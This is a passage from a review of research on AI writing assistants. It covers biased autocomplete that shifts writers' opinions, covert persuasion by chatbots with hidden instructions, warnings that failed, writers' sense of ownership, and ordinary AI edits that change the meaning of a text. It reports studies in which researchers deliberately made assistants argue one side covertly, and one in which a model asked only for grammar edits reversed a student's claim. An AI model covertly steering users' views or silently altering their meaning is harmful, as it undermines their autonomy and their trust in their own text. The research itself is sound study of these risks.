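The experiment varied whether students wrote reasons, but no group saw the same suggestions without the AI's promised benefits, so the results can't show how much those rationales contributed to the 65% or the 41%. Students who repeated a rationale may have found it persuasive, or they may have already decided to accept the change and then needed something to write. Hiding the rationale until students had written their own justification would prevent copying. Comparing that version with the usual one would show whether seeing the AI's reasons first had weakened students' own checks.

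It is also unclear why the requirement worked. Writing a reason takes time, and students might have chosen better if they had spent the same time on any related task. Being asked for a reason could also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicion alone should have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions too, but acceptance of those did not fall. This counts against general distrust, but a hint could still have made students read more closely. A comparison group that wrote something of similar length without evaluating the suggestions would help separate these explanations.

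Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the acceptance rates. All the students came from one course, and the activity did not count towards their grades, which gave them less reason to take care. The researchers did not assess the revised drafts, so nobody knows how much better the proposals became when students rejected more of the flawed suggestions.

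### The effort behind "apply all"

According to Tao and colleagues, commercial chatbots often end a list of revisions by asking once whether to make them. A writer can accept the whole list by saying yes, but one who has doubts must find the bad changes and deal with the others separately.

Replacing that single question with a required decision on every change made little difference in this experiment. About 31% of students accepted everything when they had to decide on each suggestion, compared with 32% of those who could accept the whole list at once. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a true difference of around 15 percentage points in either direction. Extra clicks might not help because students can make them without checking much. Those who accepted all eight suggestions one at a time typically took 53 seconds, which is hardly long enough to read the suggestions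 and compare them with a proposal.

When writers decide on each change separately, accepting takes as many clicks as rejecting but requires no thought, whereas writers usually need a reason to reject a change. Requiring a written justification narrows this gap because writers then need a reason to accept a change too, even if a lazy phrase will do. The share of students who accepted everything was half as large with justifications as with separate decisions alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). A tool that asked for a reason only when writers rejected a change would therefore probably make the imbalance worse.

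Writing justifications slows the review. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the typical decision time was 297 seconds with justifications and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, a document with 40 suggestions would take nearly 15 minutes longer to review. People would probably start pasting the same phrase into every box, as some students did with only eight suggestions. A tool could instead ask for reasons only where a change adds a source, alters a claim or removes a qualification, since those changes can do the most damage to a text.

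Teaching advice in Times Higher Education goes much further, recommending a "decision log" in which students accept, modify or reject each AI output. They justify each decision in 50 to 75 words, citing specific standards or professional reasoning. Eight suggestions would require 400 to 600 words of justification, more than the average proposal in the experiment. Asking for a specific standard is useful because students would have to say what they were judging the suggestion against, and "it's reasonable" would no longer be enough.

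The article also recommends a compulsory quota of rejections. This would stop students from accepting everything, but it would not help them find the bad suggestions. In Tao and colleagues' study, students who wrote justifications rejected about three in eight suggestions without any quota, and most of the suggestions they rejected were flawed. Under a quota, a student who received eight sound suggestions would still have to discard some and invent a reason for each.

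## Biased sentence completions and changes in writers' opinions

A sentence completion can change what someone argues without giving them any reason to accept it. If a writer types "In my view" and the tool proposes the rest of the sentence, they receive a position, and perhaps an argument for it, already phrased as their own. Two large studies found that completions favouring one side also change what people think, at least in surveys taken shortly afterwards. Some of the suggested sentences contained arguments about the issue, but the tools didn't explain why a writer should use them, so both studies tested suggestions rather than explanations.

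### An assistant that favoured one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. Another 508 had a GPT-3-based assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, and 491 had one whose suggestions opposed it. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant began continuing the text letter by letter, and the writer could press Tab to accept the continuation one word at a time.

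The researchers biased the model toward one side by placing a hidden instruction before the participant's text. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's continuations still took the writer's side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, but only 62% of its completions did when the writer had already begun the sentence. An assistant without such instructions would probably follow the writer's position more often, so the experiment shows only what a deliberately biased tool can do.

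### Posts changed more than opinions

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinions in the 9,223 sentences that participants wrote. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both estimates come from a logistic regression, so they probably mean the odds doubled, which would raise 28% to about 44%. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant changed the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

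Some participants may have wanted to finish quickly. Posts written in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 on this scale, compared with 0.20 for posts that took four to six minutes. The comparison is rough, since accepting whole sentences also makes people finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't fully explain it. Most participants did not let the assistant write for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole.

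Participants' opinions in the survey changed less than half as much as their posts did. Of those who wrote unaided, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Some participants probably wrote things that they did not go on to endorse in the survey.

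The researchers asked participants about their prior opinions only at the end, because asking before the task might have made people feel committed to their answers. Even these recollections differed slightly depending on the assistant, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some writers may therefore have misremembered their earlier opinions, which would make any change hard for them to notice.

### Five more issues

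Much of the same team extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The details in the table come from Dolan's (2026) news account, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

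| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Issues | Standardised testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Assistant | GPT-3.5, favouring standardised tests | GPT-4, favouring a liberal or conservative position depending on the issue |
| Main comparison | People who wrote unaided | Each person's own opinion, recorded weeks earlier |
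| Additional test | The AI's arguments as a static list | A warning before writing or a debriefing afterwards |

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes a typical completion. After a participant typed "In my view", the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment.

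On a scale from 1 to 5, participants with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those without it. Half of the participants moving one step, such as from "not sure" to the next answer, would produce a half-point difference. In the second experiment, the opinions of participants with the biased assistant also moved towards its position from where they had been weeks earlier, while the control group's did not. This is stronger evidence of a change than the 2023 study provided, because it doesn't depend on people remembering what they used to think.

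Few participants seemed to notice the bias. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people whose view the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose view it opposed, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. But the question is a poor test of awareness because it combines two judgements. A sentence against the death penalty can be reasonable without being balanced, and people don't generally expect balance from a single clause of an opinion essay.

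Writers can also feel in control while the content of their text changes. One participant in *Reactive Writers* said they felt no pressure from the assistant and added, "I have my free will, I hope."

### The same arguments as a static list

One group in the first experiment read a static list of the AI's arguments before writing, then wrote without completions. Their opinions changed less than those of people who received suggestions as they typed. The way an interface presents an argument can therefore affect how much the argument influences people.

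The comparison doesn't show which difference in presentation mattered. People saw the list before they started writing, whereas completions appeared while they were working out what to say. Completions also continued the writer's own sentence, and the writer could accept them by pressing a key. To reduce a writing tool's influence, a designer would need to know whether moving suggestions to a side panel is enough, or whether they should appear only after a first draft.

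Two related studies compared interactive help with fixed text, but in both the content also differed. In Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), *Deflecting the Value Compass*, 200 people wrote advice about dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Before one task, some discussed the dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed AI text. Afterwards, the chatbot group gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social obligations, than the group that read the text. But the fixed text only restated points already in the dilemma, while the chatbot could raise new ones.

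In the other study, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives after a cut in science funding or an attack on satellites, with inline suggestions from an AI. Compared with reading an expert's story, co-writing raised support for the related policy by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. The co-written and expert stories had different plots, so these figures don't isolate the effect of co-writing, but they do show how much results can vary by issue. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the effect was smaller for science funding because people had more settled opinions about it, as it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security.

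### Warnings that did not help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure detectably reduced the change in opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised. Their first experiment had suggested that people were influenced because they didn't recognise the bias, so pointing it out should have helped. Similar warnings had also worked against misinformation.

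Since then, warnings have reduced the influence of chatbots that try to persuade people in conversation. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their minds. A short notice that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" roughly halved the change in their opinions. Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no significant difference, so the warnings for writers probably did not fail just because they were too general.

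People may find it easier to resist an argument when they can answer it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 people discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling them that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced its influence by 28%. Those who received the strongest version of this warning also wrote more and argued back more. Writers can't argue with a sentence completion, so to resist its influence, a writer who has been warned has to check each phrase for bias while composing the next one.

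A warning after writing comes too late for that, and people who don't believe the assistant influenced them may see nothing to correct. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better beside the suggestions as they appear. An overview of the model's values could also go there.

The experiment may also have missed a modest benefit from the warnings, because its 1,097 participants were divided between the control group and those who did or did not receive a warning, leaving at most a few hundred people in each group. The result is good evidence that these warnings did not remove the effect, but weaker evidence that they did nothing to reduce it.

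### Why opinions changed

Participants' wish to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted probably explains little of the effect. Both teams took precautions against this. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask their main question straight after the writing task, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed their question with others on unrelated topics. Warning people that the assistant was biased also failed to reduce the effect, even though such a warning makes a study's purpose much easier to guess. Participants who wanted to please the researchers, or to prove their independence, should have changed their answers once warned.

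The completions might also have told people something new. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who read the AI's arguments as a static list changed their opinions less, but the arguments may still have had some effect. Jakesch and colleagues add that posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas new arguments should have persuaded people gradually. This point is weaker, because a single completion can contain a whole argument and can appear before the writer has finished the first sentence.

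The remaining possibility is that writing something makes people more likely to believe it. Williams-Ceci described three versions of this idea to Dolan:

- People feel uncomfortable when their opinion conflicts with what they have written, so they adjust the opinion. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance.
- People work out what they think partly by looking at what they have written, as self-perception theory proposes.
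- Writing in favour of one side makes its arguments easier to recall when the survey asks for an opinion, an effect known as biased scanning.

The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these three versions. In the first experiment, roughly 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also moved towards its position, which complicates all three versions. Similarly, in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the amount of AI text that people accepted had no detectable relation to their later attitudes.

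These results suggest that reading the completions may be enough to influence people. They don't rule out that writing itself also affects their opinions, because writers can reject a suggestion and still use its idea in their own words. Counting accepted suggestions could therefore miss much of an assistant's influence on opinion.

A further experiment could show everyone the same completions but let only some people accept them. If both groups changed their opinions equally, accepting the completions would not explain the change. Other participants could list the best arguments for each side before the survey. This should weaken the effect if it depends on which arguments come to mind, but someone who felt committed to their essay might not change their answer.

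### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

People use writing tools for months, so a small effect could build up or fade. The longest relevant test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which 3,160 registered voters used the researchers' own chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the version used by 1,422 people to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic fitted naturally.

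Everyone else used an ordinary version. The researchers had randomly assigned 632 of them to have one conversation, at the end of the eight weeks, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view. The conversation was part of the final survey, which about 81% of that group answered.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a scale of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
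| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation starters partway through to create more chances to raise it.

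The estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the chatbot's arguments, so lack of exposure does not fully explain why it was small. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for these arguments encountered more than twice as many of them as people whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

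### How long the change lasts

Neither of the two main writing studies surveyed participants again later. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. An earlier pilot on the same platform provides some evidence of how long such effects last. Users discussed social media, also the topic of the 2023 writing experiment, with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The difference between the two groups faded over about nine weeks.

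People also return towards their earlier opinions after open persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a follow-up one month after people discussed political issues with a model, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a longer one.

| Study | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: chat before writing advice | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Close to zero by the next writing task |
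| Velez and colleagues: covert praise of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks; 0.03 after nine, which could be chance |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: open persuasion | Not comparable | 36% to 42% of the first effect after one month |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*: open persuasion | 12.9 percentage points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

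All of these studies used chatbots, and the pilot was not preregistered. Still, given their results, most of the change in opinion from one session with a writing assistant would probably fade within weeks or months. The change could last longer if people publish the text and then have to defend it, but these studies did not test that.

### From chatbots to writing tools

The chatbot experiment doesn't refute the findings on writing, because the two situations differ in ways that probably matter. The chatbot had to bring up basic income with people who were usually asking about something else, whereas a writing assistant can suggest an opinion on the death penalty whenever someone writing about it pauses. Chatbot users also didn't have to express an opinion on basic income themselves. If people change their minds partly because of what they write, that cause was missing from most of the covert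 conversations.

The size of the effects also suggests that an AI can be persuasive even when its influence is covert. The single open conversation changed opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and the biased completions changed them by nearly half a point, although most writers did not think the assistant had influenced them. The issues and participants differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

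The chatbot experiment limits what can be predicted about a whole population. The writing experiments told everyone to write about a particular issue, but few people do this in an ordinary week. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election result.

Suppose 1% of a million voters write about an issue with a biased assistant a month before a vote. If the assistant changes the answers of 10% of them, as the favourable assistant did in 2023, that is 1,000 people. If 40% of the effect lasts until the vote, 400 people are still affected, or 0.04% of voters. The 1% is invented, and regular use could renew the effect. But the total depends as much on how often people write about the issue and how long the change lasts as on the size of the effect measured in the experiments.

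## How inline suggestions change the process of writing

The experiments on biased completions recorded what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, but not what they were thinking as they wrote. *Reactive Writers*, by some of the same researchers, investigated this and found that people who write with inline suggestions spend much of their time judging the assistant's ideas and building on them. The evidence again concerns suggestions rather than explanations, although some writers supplied reasons themselves.

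### Writing without an assistant

Much of this research starts from a model of writing that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes their central idea that writing consists of mental processes people switch between as needed, rather than successive stages. In Hayes's 2012 revision of the model, a writer proposes ideas, puts them into words, transcribes the words and evaluates the results.

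An office worker who wants a week off has an idea (ask for leave in June), finds words for it, types them and considers whether they sound polite. A paraphrasing tool gives her other words for that idea, while an inline suggestion can also supply the idea itself.

Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, used Hayes's model to study 14 people in India who wrote film reviews with an assistant based on GPT-2, an early language model. The participants talked aloud as they wrote. Suggestions played a part in all four of the model's writing processes.

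| Process | What happened when a suggestion appeared |
|---|---|
| Proposing | A writer saw "but the writing is also pretty good", disagreed, and wrote that the film's writing was weird |
| Putting into words | A writer changed "warm and funny" to "funny and heartwarming" after seeing the word "heartwarming" |
| Transcribing | A writer typed "per" and the assistant completed the word "perception" |
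| Evaluating | A writer rejected a phrase about special effects because the film had none |

The remark about weird writing contradicts the suggestion, but the writer said that the suggestion had prompted the topic.

### From a suggestion to a personal opinion

In *Reactive Writers*, 19 people from the US and UK did much the same task as in the 2023 experiment, writing about social media with an assistant that the researchers had randomly set to praise or criticise it. Right afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session on screen, paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

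The researchers identified three steps in these accounts: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalisation. A participant they call P7 described all of them.

P7 planned to write about how they used social media to find people who shared their interests. As they started typing, the assistant offered whole sentences along similar lines, and P7 turned to reading them. Attention capture is this shift from working out what to say to reading what the assistant offers.

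P7 then accepted the sentences because they "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". P7 added that they wouldn't have written those sentences themselves. In agreement-governed inclusion, the writer asks "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think?" That test is easier to pass, because people agree with many statements they would never have thought to make.

One suggestion read "overall, social media is good for society". P7 deleted "overall" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The researchers describe the result as a more qualified claim, but "social media is good for society" is at least as strong as the original, so a reader would see no sign of P7's doubts.

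Finally, P7 found the accepted sentences too general and added their own experience. The assistant had offered no rationale for a claim P7 accepted, so P7 wrote one, explaining, "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it." In this post-hoc personalisation, P7 used experience to support a claim that was already on the page, whereas in the classical account a writer's experience helps to produce the claim.

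P7 told the interviewer they didn't think the AI had influenced them, because they had rejected some of its suggestions. The suggestions they accepted could still have had an effect, though perhaps a small one, since they resembled P7's original plan. The influence on another participant, P15, is easier to see. P15 had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". These covered fake news, mental health and harassment, which P15 had not planned to discuss.

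Even suggestions that writers disliked could affect what they wrote about. Two participants wrote counterarguments to such suggestions. Another, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

### Interrupting an idea or filling a gap

Several participants said that suggestions broke their train of thought. The researchers looked for signs of this in 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. People with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one.

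Writers using the assistant had suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people writing unaided, and found they would have been on screen for 72 seconds. The assistant therefore seems to have added almost 40 seconds of pausing. The researchers attribute this to reading and judging suggestions, though some people may have been waiting for the next one.

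Part of the problem may be that inline text is hard to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers had to click a small tag to read each suggestion. They ignored 641 of 1,100 tags and carried on writing. The tools and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison with inline suggestions, but a writer can dismiss a tag without reading the suggestion.

It is less clear whether suggestions replace ideas that writers already have. Bhat and colleagues saw film reviewers replace their own wording with the assistant's, but never saw one replace their own idea with a suggested one. Suggestions influenced content most when writers had nothing in mind. In *Reactive Writers*, by contrast, one participant was still framing a sentence when a suggestion appeared. Both findings could be right, because a half-formed idea is easier to lose than a finished one, and its loss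 is harder for a researcher to observe.

Interviews are weak evidence on this point, since people have to remember thoughts they may never have completed. The replay and the lack of delay should have helped, but some questions were worded as if suggestions had an effect. The interview guide included the question "What did the suggestion make you think?" and an instruction to let participants point out similarities between a suggestion and a later sentence, then ask about inspiration. A cooperative participant might find a connection that had played no part in the writing.

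The film reviewers also described taking topics from suggestions when they spoke their thoughts aloud, and these accounts depend less on memory. But every reviewer wrote one review without the assistant, then used it for a second review, about a different film. Some differences between the two reviews may come from practice or from the films.

### Topics in suggestions and in essays

If suggestions give writers ideas, the topics of those suggestions should appear in their essays, even in the text they type themselves. To test this, the researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and essays from the logged sessions into 20 topics, such as privacy or loneliness.

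| Link between suggestions and writing on a topic | Whole essay | Words the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in how much people wrote on each topic that suggestions account for (R²) | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic if the writer saw any suggestion about it, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

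If 20% of people write about privacy when they see no suggestion about it, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that share to about 50%, and multiplying by 1.65 would raise it to about 29%.

The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from 40 averages, one for each topic and each version of the assistant, and averaging hides most of the differences between individual writers. Some topics, such as keeping in touch with friends and family, are also common in any discussion of social media, so they would appear often in both suggestions and essays even if neither affected the other.

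Writers can also influence the assistant's suggestions. The film-review assistant based its suggestions on the last 50 words a person had typed, and the GPT-3 assistant also continued the writer's text. Someone who starts typing about loneliness will probably receive suggestions about it, and would probably have written more about it anyway. The word counts are also confounded by essay length, because people who write more have more opportunities to see suggestions. The researchers describe their work as "not strictly causal".

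The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the essay text. That group wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, while the group with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. The suggestions very probably changed what people wrote about.

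The evidence is weaker for the words people typed themselves. In the critical group, typed text about addiction and distraction made up about 7.5% of the writing, or roughly half of what the group wrote on that topic. This fits the idea that people elaborate on what the assistant suggests. But the researchers did not use their topic models to compare typed text directly between the randomly assigned groups, which would be a better test than linking each person's writing to the suggestions they saw. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that writers had gone through the three steps in order.

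The assistant also ran on GPT-3, now an old model, and was deliberately one-sided. The researchers acknowledge that this bias may make the process look more common than it is with ordinary tools. A writer has to stop and judge an inline suggestion whether or not it is biased, so attention capture could well occur with ordinary assistants too. The change in topics depends more on what the model suggests. A newer model might follow the writer's direction more closely or make a new direction more appealing, and these results can't show which is more likely.

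### Mistaking fluency for expertise

Some participants accepted suggestions partly because they were well written. P1 thought the vocabulary and phrasing sounded like someone who had researched the effects of social media, and said "that's why I kinda started believing in it". Participants could also check suggestions less as their trust grew. One account describes reading suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then pressing Tab before reaching the end.

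This inference is sometimes reasonable with human writers, since people who write clearly about a subject have often studied it. It fails here because the same model wrote polished arguments for both sides, depending on its instructions. Another participant said that the writing was superior "whether it's negative or positive", which is a good reason not to treat its quality as evidence for either view.

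Writers can also trust a suggestion because they misunderstand where it comes from. Some of the film reviewers whom Bhat and colleagues studied thought the assistant was reporting what people on the internet had said about their film. One of them was using a version that the researchers had trained on negative reviews of films in general. This reviewer began with a mildly positive review but became more critical after a series of negative suggestions, later saying "I was convinced".

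These accounts show how writers explained their trust, but not how much of it came from fluent prose. To measure that, researchers would have to offer writers the same ideas in both polished and clumsy sentences.

### Feeling in control

Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in control mainly because they could reject, edit or delete any suggestion. One participant, P2, noticed that their essay had moved away from their original neutral position, but didn't mind because they could always remove a sentence.

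Accepting a suggestion seems less risky because the writer can delete it later, so the writer has less reason to think hard before pressing Tab. But a writer who broadly agrees with a sentence may never look for a reason to delete it. Writers also can't reconsider ideas that neither they nor the assistant raised. The researchers compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations influence which issues people think about by choosing what to cover.

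P2 was right to feel in control in one respect, since they could have removed anything they objected to. This shows that they consented to the text, but not where the ideas came from or what they would have written without the assistant. Reports of control are therefore poor evidence against influence, as were the analysts' own accounts in Anthropic's trial.

### Control and ownership

Researchers also study psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York. Participants wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI text for another, chose from three AI texts for a third, and simply received an AI text for the fourth.

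People felt more in control when they could edit the AI text than when they chose a text or were given one. But their sense of ownership did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI postcard, though with 30 participants the study could have missed moderate differences. Ownership was lower for all three than for the postcard they had written themselves. Across the postcards, an extra 10 points of control on a 100-point scale went with only about 2 extra points of ownership. Despite feeling less ownership of the AI postcards, most people put their own name on them, and only six or seven credited the AI for each kind.

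In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 participants more control over when they received suggestions. The editor suggested one sentence at a time, only on request, and participants could change anything they accepted. They still rated their ownership of the text about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale than for unaided writing. However, participants wrote an email unaided and used AI for a proposal and a cover letter, so part of the gap may reflect the type of text.

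When the suggestions imitated a writer's style, the writer's sense of ownership rose by 0.43 points and the share of AI text rose by about 5 percentage points. People can therefore feel that a text is more their own even when it contains more of the AI's words. Effort may have a similar effect. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites research in which people felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them. Writers who edit a suggestion contribute more to the sentence, but the idea still came from the assistant.

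Writing up an AI's idea can also make it harder to remember where the idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with short solutions to problems such as ocean plastic, either alone or with a chatbot, and then write a sentence about each. A week later, participants said whether each idea had come from them or from working with the AI.

| Who produced the idea and the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly |
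|---|---|
| The participant produced both | 92.4% |
| The participant had the idea and used AI for the sentence | 64.0% |
| AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence | 37.7% |
| AI helped with both | 79.3% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time, so 37.7% accuracy suggests that people were mistaking the AI's ideas for their own, rather than just forgetting where they came from. The study used a chatbot instead of inline suggestions, and the ideas were only a few words long. But people remembered sources worst when the AI supplied an idea and they developed it in their own words, which is also what happens in post-hoc personalisation.

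## What ordinary AI suggestions and rewrites do to meaning, stance and style

The assistants in the experiments on opinion had hidden instructions to favour one side. Most people write with tools that have no such instructions, and many use them only to polish something they have already written. Even these tools often make a claim stronger or weaker, occasionally reverse it, and make different people's writing more alike. The studies of these tools examined suggested and rewritten text, and none tested the effect of giving writers a reason to accept a change.

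### Essays that took no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 participants to have access to a chatbot, to use however they liked, and 45 to write without one. Of the 55 with access, 28 generated little or none of their text with the chatbot, and 27 relied on it heavily.

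A language model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without a chatbot. The increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The researchers randomised who had access to the chatbot, but not how heavily people used it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one without it. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey what users thought, but to show that, they would have needed to compare each essay with an opinion its writer had recorded beforehand.

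Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with the result. They did not report struggling significantly less with the writing.

### Asking only for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a more cautious use of AI, in which a person writes the whole text and a model only revises it. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each came with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three models, with requests that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. The students' revisions show what people did with the same feedback.

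One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked for grammar edits, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, which contradicts the new reason. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that the country could be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

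The researchers measured such changes across all the essays by reducing each text's embedding (its list of numbers) to the two dimensions that capture the most variation between texts, then drawing an arrow from each draft to its revision. A longer arrow means a larger change, and arrows that point the same way mean the texts changed in similar ways.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, mostly pointed the same way, and ended in an area of the chart that contained no human essays. Requests to complete or expand an essay changed it the most, but requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections also changed it noticeably.

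These arrows can reflect changes in style as well as meaning, because embeddings also depend on wording. The two dimensions may mainly capture the difference between human and AI prose. A long arrow therefore doesn't prove that an essay's conclusion changed.

Word counts give clearer evidence of unrequested changes in style. When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by 40% to 87% and cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%. The students typically changed their use of any word type by less than 5%. For changed conclusions, the researchers rely on examples like the one about America's readiness, and say such changes were frequent and tended to favour self-driving cars.

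The expert feedback makes the grammar test harder to interpret. It included advice on claims and evidence, which could have led a model to change the argument even when it was told to correct only grammar. This probably doesn't explain all the changes, because the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more when they had no feedback.

### How readers see the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether writers who check an AI's text before using it catch changes like these. For each of three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, 1,501 adults in the UK rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph.

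The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. When they then compared the two versions, they preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it expressed their opinion better.

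A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved. The table shows some of the differences, excluding cases where writers preferred their own version.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
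| Writer is angry | −3.7 |
| Writer has more education | Odds multiplied by 5.3 |
| Writer is a native English speaker | Odds multiplied by 4.1 |

These figures combine drafting with revision. Readers rated 20 impressions on a 100-point scale, and the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating. It was 6.0 points when the model had the full paragraph and an instruction to improve it, and 4.8 when the instruction was to rewrite it. Giving the model a complete draft therefore roughly halved the change in readers' impressions.

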